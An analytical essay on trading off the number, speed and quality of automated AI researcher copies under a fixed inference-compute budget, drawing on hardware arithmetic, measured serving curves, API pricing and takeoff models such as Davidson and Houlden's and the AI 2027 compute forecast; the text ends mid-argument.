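# Quality, quantity and speed tradeoffs in sizing populations of automated AI researchers

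## Automated researchers, inference compute and the three ways to spend it

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human researcher at an AI company. It proposes ideas for better models, writes the code to test them, runs the experiments and interprets the results. Each copy occupies computer chips while it works, so a developer with a limited number of chips can run a few copies of its best model, many copies of a model that needs less compute, or fewer copies that each run faster. Forecasts of how much AI would accelerate AI research depend on the relative value of these options.

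A copy here means one running instance of a model working on a task, and the headcount is the number of copies working at once. Speed is how fast one copy thinks, measured in tokens per second or as a multiple of human thinking speed. Quality is how good one copy is at research, regardless of its speed or cost. Copies run on inference compute, the computing power a developer uses to run trained models. Their research also needs experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, for example by training small trial models.

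### What a token costs

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the chips run the text so far through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. This gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. *Framing LLM Inference* describes this loop and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the chips from reprocessing earlier tokens on every pass. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce a line of reasoning in order. A second copy can start its own line of reasoning, but it cannot produce the thousandth token of the first copy's reasoning before the first copy has produced the other 999.

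*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts two operations per parameter per token for a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 billion operations per token. A chip that performs, say, a quadrillion operations a second would need at least 0.00014 seconds for that, and longer if it has to wait for parameters to arrive from memory. Erdil expresses the cost of a token as the chip time it takes up.

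A model's parameters don't change while it runs, so one trained model can serve as many researchers. Chips can apply the same parameters to many texts at once, although each text needs its own KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains. The developer can also load the parameters onto more chips. Either way, it pays for training once and then only for tokens, whereas a company that wants one more human researcher has to find and train another person. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, therefore treat extra inference compute as equivalent to a larger pool of researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

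### The budget identity

One piece of accounting ties the choices together:

copies × speed × cost per token = inference budget

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, which supply 1,000 chip-seconds every second. Generating a token with its most capable model, the frontier model, takes 0.01 chip-seconds when each copy runs at 50 tokens per second. The chips can then produce 100,000 tokens per second, enough for 2,000 copies. The table compares this with two alternatives. All the figures are invented.

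| Choice | Cost per token (chip-seconds) | Speed of one copy (tokens per second) | Copies | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 0.01 | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Cheaper model | 0.001 | 50 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frontier model, run faster | 0.02 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |

The cheaper model gives ten times the headcount, with an unspecified loss of quality. Doubling the frontier model's speed cuts the headcount to a quarter, because each researcher uses twice as many tokens in the same time and, in this example, each token costs twice as much. The direction of that price change is realistic. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of work by Erdil that it published, describes developers paying more per token for higher speed. How steeply the price rises depends on the chips.

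The number of tokens generated does not measure how much research gets done. Two models may need very different numbers of tokens to reach the same conclusion, and a million tokens from a mediocre researcher may contain no idea worth testing. The identity shows which combinations fit within a developer's compute budget, but it does not show which of them produces the most progress.

### An early version of the distinction

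The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the same three dimensions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

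The summary also compares speed with group size. Someone who searches the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective needs work that divides into parts, loses time to communication, and cannot finish any single part as quickly as a fast individual. The summary's conclusion is that a speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

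That argument ignores how many copies must be given up for speed. The table above compares 500 fast copies with 2,000 slow ones, and a general preference for speed does not settle which group would make more progress. Quality is even harder to quantify. The reading-group author points out that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor, which a forecaster must do to trade it against headcount.

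### Effective compute

Most forecasters base their scale for quality on the training process. A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding better methods or data. Effective compute combines the two. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference date. If today's methods need a quarter of the compute that the reference methods needed to reach a given level of capability, a training run of 10^25 operations counts as 4 × 10^25.

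The efficiency gain is uncertain. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and the published estimates it collects for pre-training, the main stage of training, range from around 1.1× to 300×. A single multiplier also makes sense only if a better method saves the same factor at every scale, and the saving from some methods changes with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, replacing an older architecture (the LSTM) with a modern transformer saved a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. A "doubling of effective compute" is therefore an imprecise unit. Even a perfect measure of effective compute would not show how much better at research a model became. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a quality exchange rate, q, which is the number of headcount doublings worth as much as one doubling of effective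 training compute. Estimates of q vary considerably.

### Distillation

Developers can choose to run a smaller model than the largest one they can train. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model keeps much of the larger one's ability while needing less compute to run. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, though BERT had to be trained first. By Erdil's count of two operations per parameter, 40% fewer parameters means 40% less arithmetic per token, so the same budget would run about 1.7 times as many copies at the same speed. BERT analyses text and does not generate it, so the example illustrates little beyond this ratio. A 3% loss on language tests could also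 mean a much larger loss on the hardest parts of research, or hardly any.

### How a takeoff model works

A quantitative takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The model's inputs are research labour and experiment compute, and its output is progress in software. Eth and Davidson use "software" to cover practically everything except the hardware: architectures, training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the scaffolding of tools and programs around a model. Better software then supplies more or better research labour, which creates a feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect this loop to begin before any loop that runs through chip design or chip factories, because its main delay is the roughly three months it takes to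 train a new model.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the loop as three equations:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (b · L)^α · (c · C)^(1−α)

L = d · S

The symbols have the following meanings.

- S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- R is the total research input, a blend of labour and experiments.
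- L is the cognitive labour that goes into improving software.
- C is experiment compute, which Davidson and Houlden hold constant.
- α, the labour share, sets how much of the research input comes from labour; the rest comes from experiment compute. Their median value is 0.5.
- λ, the parallel exponent, expresses the waste when many researchers work side by side: they duplicate one another's efforts or wait for one another's results. At the median of 0.6, doubling the input to parallel work raises its yield by about half.
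- β expresses how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.
- a, b, c and d are constants that fit the equations to the pace of progress at the start.

Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software. With experiment compute and the level of software fixed, doubling labour multiplies that rate by 2 to the power λα. Davidson and Houlden write λα as p. At their median values p is 0.3, so doubling labour makes software grow about 23% faster.

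The third equation turns this into a feedback loop. When software doubles, labour doubles with it, which raises the pace of progress by that 23%, but the next improvement is also harder to find, which lowers it. The ratio λα/β determines which effect is larger. Davidson and Houlden call this ratio r, the returns to software research. It is an empirical measure of how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without further help. At their median estimate of 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before; at 0.8, it would take about 5% longer. In their simulations, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software hits a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. They acknowledge that this pattern of decline could easily be wrong in either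 direction.

The second equation also assumes that labour and experiments combine in the form economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which more labour always raises the pace somewhat, however scarce experiments become. A model with a hard limit on what labour can do without experiments would behave differently at large headcounts.

L is an awkward term for a developer with a budget to divide, because it is a single number for all cognitive labour and must combine headcount, speed and quality. Davidson and Houlden convert everything into parallel copies. They count software as having doubled when the same compute runs twice as many copies, or when a gain in capability or speed raises the pace of progress by as much as twice the copies would. They describe the conversion for capability as speculative, but both the assumed value of r and the strength of the whole feedback depend partly on it.

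In their equations above, λ applies to the whole research input, including experiments. To estimate the immediate effect of automation, they use a variant in which λ applies only to headcount, so the penalty for parallel work doesn't reduce gains from speed. The variant also gives experiment compute more weight, with an exponent of 0.5 at the medians instead of 0.3.

### What "full automation" leaves open

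Eth and Davidson define full automation as having AI systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. This definition does not determine the speedup, which is the pace of software progress divided by its pace without AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden point out that a developer could automate its research by replacing each employee with one slightly better AI system, or with a million much better ones. Both would count as full automation, but research labour would barely rise in the first case and would rise enormously in the second.

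Davidson and Houlden therefore use this definition: AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which increases cognitive labour 900-fold. A company with 1,000 human researchers would have 30,000 automated ones, as good on average as its average employee. They add that real systems will have different strengths and weaknesses from humans, so the definition covers any AI that would have the same effect on progress as such a population.

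The choice of 30 and 30 is a compromise. Under a weaker definition, such as a tenfold increase in labour, the simulated acceleration would start slowly, and a simulation that holds compute constant would leave out the boost from the new chips developers would keep adding. Under a much stronger definition, such as a 100,000-fold increase, a large part of the acceleration would have happened before the simulation began. The definition still allows a wide range of outcomes. Their simple economic model puts the speedup at about 15, but it is only one of several methods they compare.

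All three quantities in the definition matter. Nine hundred copies per researcher at human speed would also multiply labour by 900 in a naive count, but they would yield less progress in the variant model, which penalises headcount but not speed. Davidson and Houlden contrast their population with the "superhuman AI researcher" of the forecast *AI 2027*, which has the same numbers and speed but the ability of the best human researcher. They expect one researcher of that calibre to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

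We can use the budget identity to estimate how many chips this definition requires. Suppose human thinking corresponds to 10 tokens per second, another invented figure. Each of the 30,000 copies then needs 300 tokens per second, and together they need 9 million. At the earlier rate of 0.01 chip-seconds per token, that takes 90,000 chips. The true number would be higher, because that rate assumed each copy ran at only 50 tokens per second.

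## How the same chips run many slow copies or a few fast ones

Faster copies use more chip time per token because of how chips fetch data from memory. The increase depends on how many copies share each fetch and how many chips share the work.

### Batching

To produce a token, a chip runs the model once, which is called a forward pass. It has to move the model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic units and then calculate with them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move this data, in terabytes per second (TB/s). *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, compares the time for each step in a 16-layer network that takes up half a gigabyte and runs on an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. For a single input, the arithmetic takes 1.6 microseconds and reading the parameters takes 330, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99%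 of the time.

Batching reduces this waste because the chip reads each parameter once for many inputs. With 256 inputs in the batch, the chip in Steinhardt's example spends about 350 microseconds reading parameters and 400 on arithmetic, and the two can overlap. The chip produces 256 results in slightly more time than it needed for one, so the chip time per result falls by a factor of about 210.

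Larger batches stop raising total output once arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) locates this point for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack reads 576 TB/s, so each pass takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, total output rises until about 870 users share the rack. Beyond that, each extra user only slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit falls to 130 users because longer texts need much more arithmetic.

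### The KV cache

Batching doesn't reduce the memory or bandwidth that the KV caches need, since each copy has its own cache and the chips have to read it for every new token. A longer text therefore takes up more memory, which limits batch size, and more bandwidth, which slows the batch down.

Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, which Epoch AI puts at 0.28 gigabytes per copy at about 8,500 tokens. By our arithmetic, about 1,800 caches of that size take as long to read as the parameters. An automated researcher on a long task would probably have more text than that in its cache. *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports a median input of 140,000 tokens for the recorded coding-agent sessions that the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis replays as a benchmark. At that length, about 110 copies of Kimi K2.6 would double the data the chips read per pass.

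### Splitting a model across chips

A developer can also spread one set of parameters over a group of chips. Each chip reads and multiplies only its own part, and the chips then combine their results. In Steinhardt's example, four A100s cut the time for a layer from 25 microseconds to about 6.

Putting more chips in each group speeds up every copy the group serves but leaves the developer with fewer groups. A thousand chips can form 1,000 groups of one or 500 groups of two. If each group's batch size stays the same, doubling the number of chips per group doubles each copy's speed and halves the number of copies, so the chips produce as many tokens as before.

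This one-for-one trade ends when communication takes up much of each pass. The chips must exchange results after every multiplication, and even a tiny message takes time to arrive. Steinhardt puts the delay from memory and network at 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, needs 160 multiplications in sequence. Allowing for this delay and realistic efficiency, he estimates a well-used cluster of A100s could complete a pass in 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens per second for each copy.

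### The curve behind AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, uses these principles to estimate how many automated researchers a leading AI company could run. In the forecast, the company designs its own inference chip with 720 TB/s of bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. Both figures exceed those of an entire 72-chip GB200 rack, which has 576 TB/s and 13.4 terabytes. The model has 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 5 terabytes in total.

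Dean calculates both ends of the tradeoff for 1,000 of these chips. At the slow end, every chip holds a full set of parameters. With 1.8 terabytes reserved for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for KV caches, enough for 440 copies per chip. Each pass reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 11 terabytes of caches, so at 720 terabytes per second each copy generates 45 tokens per second. The thousand chips together run 440,000 copies at this speed.

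At the fast end, each group of ten chips shares one set of parameters and serves ten copies, so the thousand chips run only 1,000 copies. A pass reads about 5.3 terabytes, and ten chips together read 7,200 TB/s, so each copy runs at about 1,350 tokens per second.

We can derive the curve between these ends. Eleven terabytes for 440 copies is 0.025 terabytes per copy. With k chips per group and a batch of b copies:

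speed = 720k / (5 + 0.025b)

copies = 1,000b / k

total tokens per second = 720,000b / (5 + 0.025b)

The third line is the product of the first two, and k cancels out. If communication adds no overhead, the total depends only on the batch, not on the size of the groups.

| Chips per group (k) | Copies per batch (b) | Copies on 1,000 chips | Speed (tokens per second) | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
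| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 10 | 440 | 44,000 | 450 | 19.8 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,371 | 1.4 million |
| 30 | 440 | 14,700 | 1,350 | 19.8 million |

Moving from many slow copies to a few fast ones involves two changes, which trade copies for speed at very different rates. Splitting the model over ten chips makes each copy ten times faster but leaves a tenth as many copies. Shrinking the batch from 440 to 10 makes each copy another 3 times faster but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 44. Shrinking the batch further would add little speed, because the chips have to read the 5 terabytes of parameters even for a single copy.

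Without communication limits, the 30-chip groups with full batches in the last row would match the speed of Dean's fast end while running almost 15 times as many copies. Dean stops at ten chips because wider groups would run into communication bottlenecks, and assumes that ten chips do not. On current hardware, a ten-chip group would correspond to about ten racks, or 720 GPUs (the standard type of AI chip). If each of the model's 250 layers needs two multiplications in sequence, Steinhardt's delay of 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication adds 0.5 to 1 millisecond per token. At 1,350 tokens per second, the whole pass must finish in 0.74 milliseconds. Adding the delay to this reading time lowers the fast end to between 580 and 810 tokens per second.

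At the slow end, memory can limit the number of copies. Dean describes texts of 20,000 tokens and a model with a hidden dimension (the number of values that represent each token within a layer) of 50,000. With 250 layers, an uncompressed 4-bit cache would take up 250 gigabytes per copy, ten times the 25 gigabytes that a batch of 440 implies. With caches of that size, the thousand chips could run only 44,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. Compression could well close the gap, since 25 gigabytes allows 1,250 kilobytes per token of text and Kimi K2.6, a much smaller model, needs only about 33. But longer texts would use up the savings. At 140,000 tokens, even a cache compressed to 1,250 kilobytes per token would leave room for only about 63 copies per chip.

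Arithmetic is also a constraint at this end. Dean rates each chip at 100 times the 16-bit arithmetic of an Nvidia H100, or 10^17 operations per second. If 4-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast, the limit is 4 × 10^17. Erdil counts two operations per parameter for each token, so a dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs 2 × 10^13 operations per token. Generating 19,800 tokens per second would use nearly all of that capacity, and real systems fall well short of their rated maximum. A mixture-of-experts model would need less arithmetic because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

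### The point the forecast chose

Dean places the company's researchers somewhere in the middle of the curve in each quarter of 2027. The number of chips is based on the assumption that the company uses 6% of its compute to run these researchers. We calculated the last column by multiplication.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Parameters | Copies | Speed (tokens per second) | Total tokens per second |
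|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

Our formula reproduces the first row with groups of four chips and batches of 300. The other rows fit groups of about six chips and batches of roughly 340 to 410, if the cache stays at 25 gigabytes per copy as the model shrinks. The fixed cache size also explains why a model with a fifth of the parameters yields only about 1.5 times as many tokens per chip. With 25-gigabyte caches, a chip that reads 720 TB/s can generate at most 28,800 tokens per second, even if the parameters take up no space.

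The hardware calculation gives no reason to choose these points over others. The same 4,000 chips could run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens per second or about 4,000 copies at 1,370. Dean speculates, admittedly naively, that the company would have a "roughly even preference" for copies and speed, and expects the preference to shift slightly towards speed in 2028. Which point would produce the most research depends on how much speed adds to a researcher's output.

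The summary at the top of the forecast gives a larger population of about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Dean equates that speed with 500 words per second, or 667 tokens per second at the common conversion of four tokens to three words. A million copies would therefore generate 667 million tokens per second. That is 2.6 times the total in the fourth-quarter row, and more than double the 288 million that 10,000 chips could reach with 25-gigabyte caches. Dates may explain part of the difference, since the summary describes the end of the year and the table covers whole quarters. Even so, that population would need smaller caches or more chips than the detailed calculation provides.

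The speedup over humans is also uncertain because estimates of how fast people think differ. Dean's conversion implies 10 words, or 13 tokens, per second. Steinhardt (2023), *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, uses 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second, based on research into inner speech. The fourth quarter's 430 tokens per second is 32 times human speed at Dean's rate and 51 times at Steinhardt's. The same research found that people think in fragments, which would amount to about 4,200 words per minute if expanded into full sentences. At that rate, 430 tokens per second is less than five times human speed.

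### Steinhardt's rule

Steinhardt's general rule is that a developer can make each copy k² times as fast by accepting a k-fold reduction in total output. (This k is unrelated to the number of chips per group above.) Because total output is the number of copies times their speed, the number of copies falls by a factor of k³. Doubling the speed therefore divides the number of copies by about 2.8.

*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* derives the tradeoff between the speed and number of copies. Suppose the developer has split the model into the smallest blocks that keep every chip busy. Each chip holds a square block of parameters and processes a batch of inputs. If the developer then shrinks the sides of the block and the batch by a factor of k, the arithmetic per chip falls by k³, but the data it has to read falls only by k². Reading becomes the bottleneck, so the pass takes 1/k² of the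 earlier time, and the chip is computing for only 1/k of the pass. Each group of chips running the model needs k² times as many chips and serves 1/k as many copies, so the same set of chips runs 1/k³ as many copies in total.

The rule applies only beyond the point where copies can be traded one-for-one for speed. Up to that point, Steinhardt also assumes that splitting a model across machines causes almost no loss of efficiency, although he expects some in practice. He calculates that running GPT-3 on 72 machines instead of one would in theory make it 72 times as fast, but estimates that it would be about 30 times as fast after overheads.

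Steinhardt's main forecast for 2030 is a model that thinks at five times human speed when its developer wants the highest total output, with enough compute for 1.8 million copies. Under the rule with k = 5, the same compute could instead run 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. Later in the same post, however, he gives a fifth as many copies at that speed, or 360,000, which overestimates the fast population by a factor of 25. His figure contradicts the rule because it would make total output rise fivefold instead of falling fivefold.

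Steinhardt says the derivation assumes that all the important operations run efficiently in large batches, which he notes is somewhat false for attention, the part of the model that reads the KV cache. It also assumes that the connections between chips never become the bottleneck, and it ignores fixed delays. He expected the rule to hold for speed gains of at least 100-fold.

### What measured systems achieve

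SemiAnalysis runs open models on many combinations of chips and software, and records the speed per user and the total output per chip. In one set of measurements from August 2026, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. Speed rose by a factor of 10 and output fell by a factor of 30, so the number of copies fell by a factor of about 300. Under Steinhardt's rule, the number of copies would have fallen by a factor of 34. On Dean's curve, splitting alone would have given the same speed while reducing the number of copies by a factor of 10.

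A second curve covers a much narrower range. For the open model GLM 5.3 on GB200 racks, SemiAnalysis measured 14,234 tokens per second per chip when each user received 135 tokens per second, and 9,530 when each user received 187. The 39% gain in speed roughly halved the number of copies. Under Steinhardt's rule, the number would have fallen by about 40%.

The losses at high speed come mainly from delays that bandwidth calculations leave out. SemiAnalysis estimates that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has enough bandwidth to run GLM-5 at 3,047 tokens per second for a single user, but GPUs fall far short of that in practice. They execute a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and starting and coordinating each one takes time. This overhead is small next to the useful work in a large batch, but it can take up most of each pass through the model when the batch size is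 one. Memory bandwidth has grown two- or threefold with each generation of chips, while the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

Epoch AI has put numbers on these losses. It fitted its model of inference to 111 of SemiAnalysis' test runs, all with Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips, and found that the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. We can apply the last two figures to Dean's curve:

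| Point on the curve | Forecast speed (tokens per second) | Speed with measured losses |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end (k = 1, b = 440) | 45 | 13 |
| First quarter of 2027 (k = 4, b = 300) | 230 | 51 |
| Fast end (k = 10, b = 10) | 1,371 | 135 |

The fast end loses a factor of 10 and the slow end a factor of 3.5. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, would recover some of this. According to Epoch AI, it can produce up to three times as much output at a given batch size, as long as the chips have spare computing capacity. The correction is also rough, because it assumes that a forecast chip will have the weaknesses of 2026 GPUs and software. Still, Dean's conclusion that accounting more fully for communication would not change the curves much looks doubtful at the fast end.

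Better engineering can reduce how much output is lost by running a model faster. TileRT, a program for Nvidia chips, compiles the whole model into one continuously running program, which avoids most of the starting and stopping. On eight B200 chips it reached 340 tokens per second with GLM-5, serving one user at a time. SemiAnalysis compares it with a conventional system on newer GB300 chips that gave each of 12 users 154 tokens per second. TileRT was 2.2 times as fast but produced a third fewer tokens per chip. Steinhardt's rule predicts almost exactly that loss, but the two systems differ in chips, software and number format, so the comparison doesn't show the tradeoff within a single system.

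Connections between chips also matter. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that, at 75 tokens per second per user, GB200 racks delivered up to 55 times the performance of the older H100. By Dean's figures, the bandwidth of a single chip rose only 2.2-fold between the two generations. Number formats and software explain some of the remaining gain, but a rack that closely connects 72 chips also lets a developer use much larger groups of chips before communication slows them down. The Cerebras wafer-scale processor, which is designed for speed, goes further by keeping its working data in memory on the processor. That memory has 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth but holds only 44 gigabytes, far too little for one unit to store a frontier model's parameters.

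### What developers charge for speed

Prices give some evidence about frontier models, whose serving curves are not public. Anthropic charges a higher price for a faster version of some of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, this version produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second and is the same model with the same capabilities, so the extra charge is close to a pure price for speed.

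When Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the standard rate. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, lists the prices as $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, citing Anthropic's announcement, reports that Opus 4.8 kept the same standard prices but lowered the fast mode prices to $10 and $50. The same 2.5-fold speedup therefore cost twice the standard rate. For the later Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for fast mode.

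If prices were proportional to chip time, a developer that switched all its copies to fast mode could run a fifteenth as many at the first price and a fifth as many at the second. Under Steinhardt's rule, it could run a quarter as many. For each case, the next table gives the average factor by which the number of copies falls when speed doubles, over the range of speeds covered.

| Basis | Gain in speed | Rise in cost per token | Fall in copies per doubling of speed |
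|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's curve, splitting only | 10× | none | 2.0× |
| Steinhardt's rule | any | square root of the gain | 2.8× |
| Price of fast mode, Opus 4.8 | 2.5× | 2× | 3.4× |
| Dean's curve, end to end | 30× | 14× | 3.4× |
| GLM 5.3 on GB200 racks | 1.4× | 1.5× | 4.7× |
| GPU curve from 25 to 260 tokens per second | 10× | 30× | 5.4× |
| Price of fast mode, Opus 4.6 | 2.5× | 6× | 7.8× |

The prices are weaker evidence than the measurements. Anthropic's fast mode speeds up only output, but it raises the prices of input and output tokens by the same factor, so the surcharge cannot simply be the cost of the extra chip time. SemiAnalysis suggests that fast modes may carry higher profit margins. If so, the true cost of speed is lower than the surcharge implies. The threefold price cut could reflect better software, a smaller margin or both. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode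 trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommended standard mode for long autonomous runs at launch. Automated researchers would do this kind of work, but the advice was for customers who pay the surcharge and may have no deadline. A developer racing to improve its own models might value the time more highly.

The number of slow copies a developer must give up for each faster one in 2027 depends on its starting point, so the measured systems do not settle it either. A developer whose copies run slowly in large batches may be able to double their speed while giving up only about half of them, by using wider groups of chips. One that already runs small batches would have to give up far more. At 230 to 430 tokens per second, the range Dean chose, speeding up copies on current GPUs mostly means a large loss in their number, and the forecast relies on much better hardware to make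 that loss small. At the rates in the table, a researcher who thinks twice as fast would have to be worth between two and eight ordinary ones to justify the switch.

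## What a faster researcher is worth compared with an additional one

Doubling the speed of a team of researchers is worth more than doubling its headcount, because groups lose some effort when they divide their work. Without that loss, one researcher who thinks twice as fast would be worth exactly two ordinary ones. The parallel exponent λ expresses the size of the difference. In the simplest version of the model, N copies supply N^λ times the labour of one copy, while a copy that thinks s times as fast supplies s times the labour. Matching one copy that thinks twice as fast therefore takes about 3.2 ordinary copies at λ = 0.6 and about 10 at λ = 0.3.

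### Why each additional researcher adds less

Adding researchers helps less than speeding them up partly because researchers can duplicate each other's work. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that research has no such guarantee, because a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

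An invented example shows how duplication grows with headcount. Suppose a field has 20 promising ideas and each team picks one at random. On average, 10 teams would cover 8 different ideas, 20 teams about 13, and 40 teams about 17. Going from 10 to 20 teams raises the number of ideas covered by 60%, or λ = 0.68. Going from 20 to 40 raises it by 36%, or λ = 0.44.

Coordinating to avoid duplication also takes effort, because researchers must read one another's results, agree on who tries what, and combine the pieces. Some steps have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, they cannot double productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

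Faster thinking shortens the mental steps in each round but not the training run, where each calculation depends on earlier ones. Takeoff models usually account for this through the labour share α and use λ only for losses among the researchers. A constant λ implies that every doubling of headcount multiplies labour by the same factor, whether the group grows from 10 to 20 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

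### How 900 times the labour becomes 15 times the pace

With experiment compute and the level of software held constant, the formula that Davidson and Houlden use for the initial speedup reduces to:

pace = (N^λ × s)^α

Here N is the increase in headcount and s the increase in speed, both 30 in their definition of full automation. At their median values of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the extra headcount multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. The extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give a speedup of 15. (Their web page prints the exponent for headcount as α to the power λ, which would give 9.4. The stated result of 2.8 requires α times λ.)

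The same 900-fold increase in labour could take other forms. By our arithmetic, 900 copies per researcher at human speed would raise the pace by a factor of 7.7, while one copy at 900 times human speed would raise it by a factor of 30. A forecaster who knows only that labour has grown 900-fold could be wrong about the speedup by a factor of about four.

This preference for speed comes entirely from the choice of formula. In Davidson and Houlden's main equations, λ also applies to speed, and all three populations would raise the pace by a factor of 7.7. The argument for exempting speed is that a single researcher doesn't accidentally duplicate their own work or wait for colleagues. But a very fast researcher does wait for experiments. A ten-hour experiment would last the equivalent of a year at 900 times human speed, and twelve and a half days at 30 times. The formula uses α to discount speed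 and headcount equally for this wait, although a researcher with a year between results probably gets less out of each extra day of thought than one with two weeks.

### The best split on the forecast hardware

We can use the formula to choose a point on the hardware curve from Dean's forecast for 2027. With ten chips per group and b copies per batch, 1,000 chips run 100b copies, each at 7,200 / (5 + 0.025b) tokens per second. The best batch maximises copies^λ × speed, which gives:

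b = 200λ / (1 − λ)

The labour share α changes the speedup but not which batch is best, since every option is raised to the same power. The last two columns compare the best split with the slow and fast ends of the curve.

| λ | Best number of copies | Speed (tokens per second) | Pace relative to slow end | Pace relative to fast end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8,600 | 1,008 | 2.6× | 1.2× |
| 0.6 | 30,000 | 576 | 1.6× | 1.8× |
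| 0.8 | 80,000 | 288 | 1.3× | 2.6× |

The best headcount varies almost tenfold over this range of λ, but choosing the wrong one slows research relatively little. A developer that assumes λ = 0.6 and runs 30,000 copies would lose about 9% of the possible pace if the true value were 0.3, and about 4% if it were 0.8. If λ is 0.6, a developer that chose either extreme would still get more than half the best pace. The row for λ = 0.8 is slightly optimistic, because a dense model would need about 15% more arithmetic than the forecast chips can do.

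Dean's choice for early 2027 is close to the best split. His 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second fit batches of 300, which is the best size for λ = 0.6, but they run on groups of four chips. Groups of ten would give 120,000 copies at 576 tokens per second and raise the pace by 20%. Whenever λ is below 1, wider groups are worthwhile as long as they don't reduce total output.

On real chips, the best split would shift towards more, slower copies. If we apply the losses that Epoch AI measured on current GPUs, including the fixed delay per pass, the best split for λ = 0.6 becomes about 95,000 copies at 55 tokens per second. The delay doesn't depend on batch size, so a developer gains little speed by shrinking the batch.

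More generally, if doubling the speed divides the number of copies by F, it increases labour only when F^λ is less than 2. Under Steinhardt's rule, F is 2.8, so the break-even value of λ is 2/3. The developer should keep trading copies for speed below that value, for as long as the rule holds, and trade speed for copies above it. At λ = 0.6, doubling the speed under this rule would add only 7% to labour. The table gives the break-even λ for each exchange rate from the hardware comparison.

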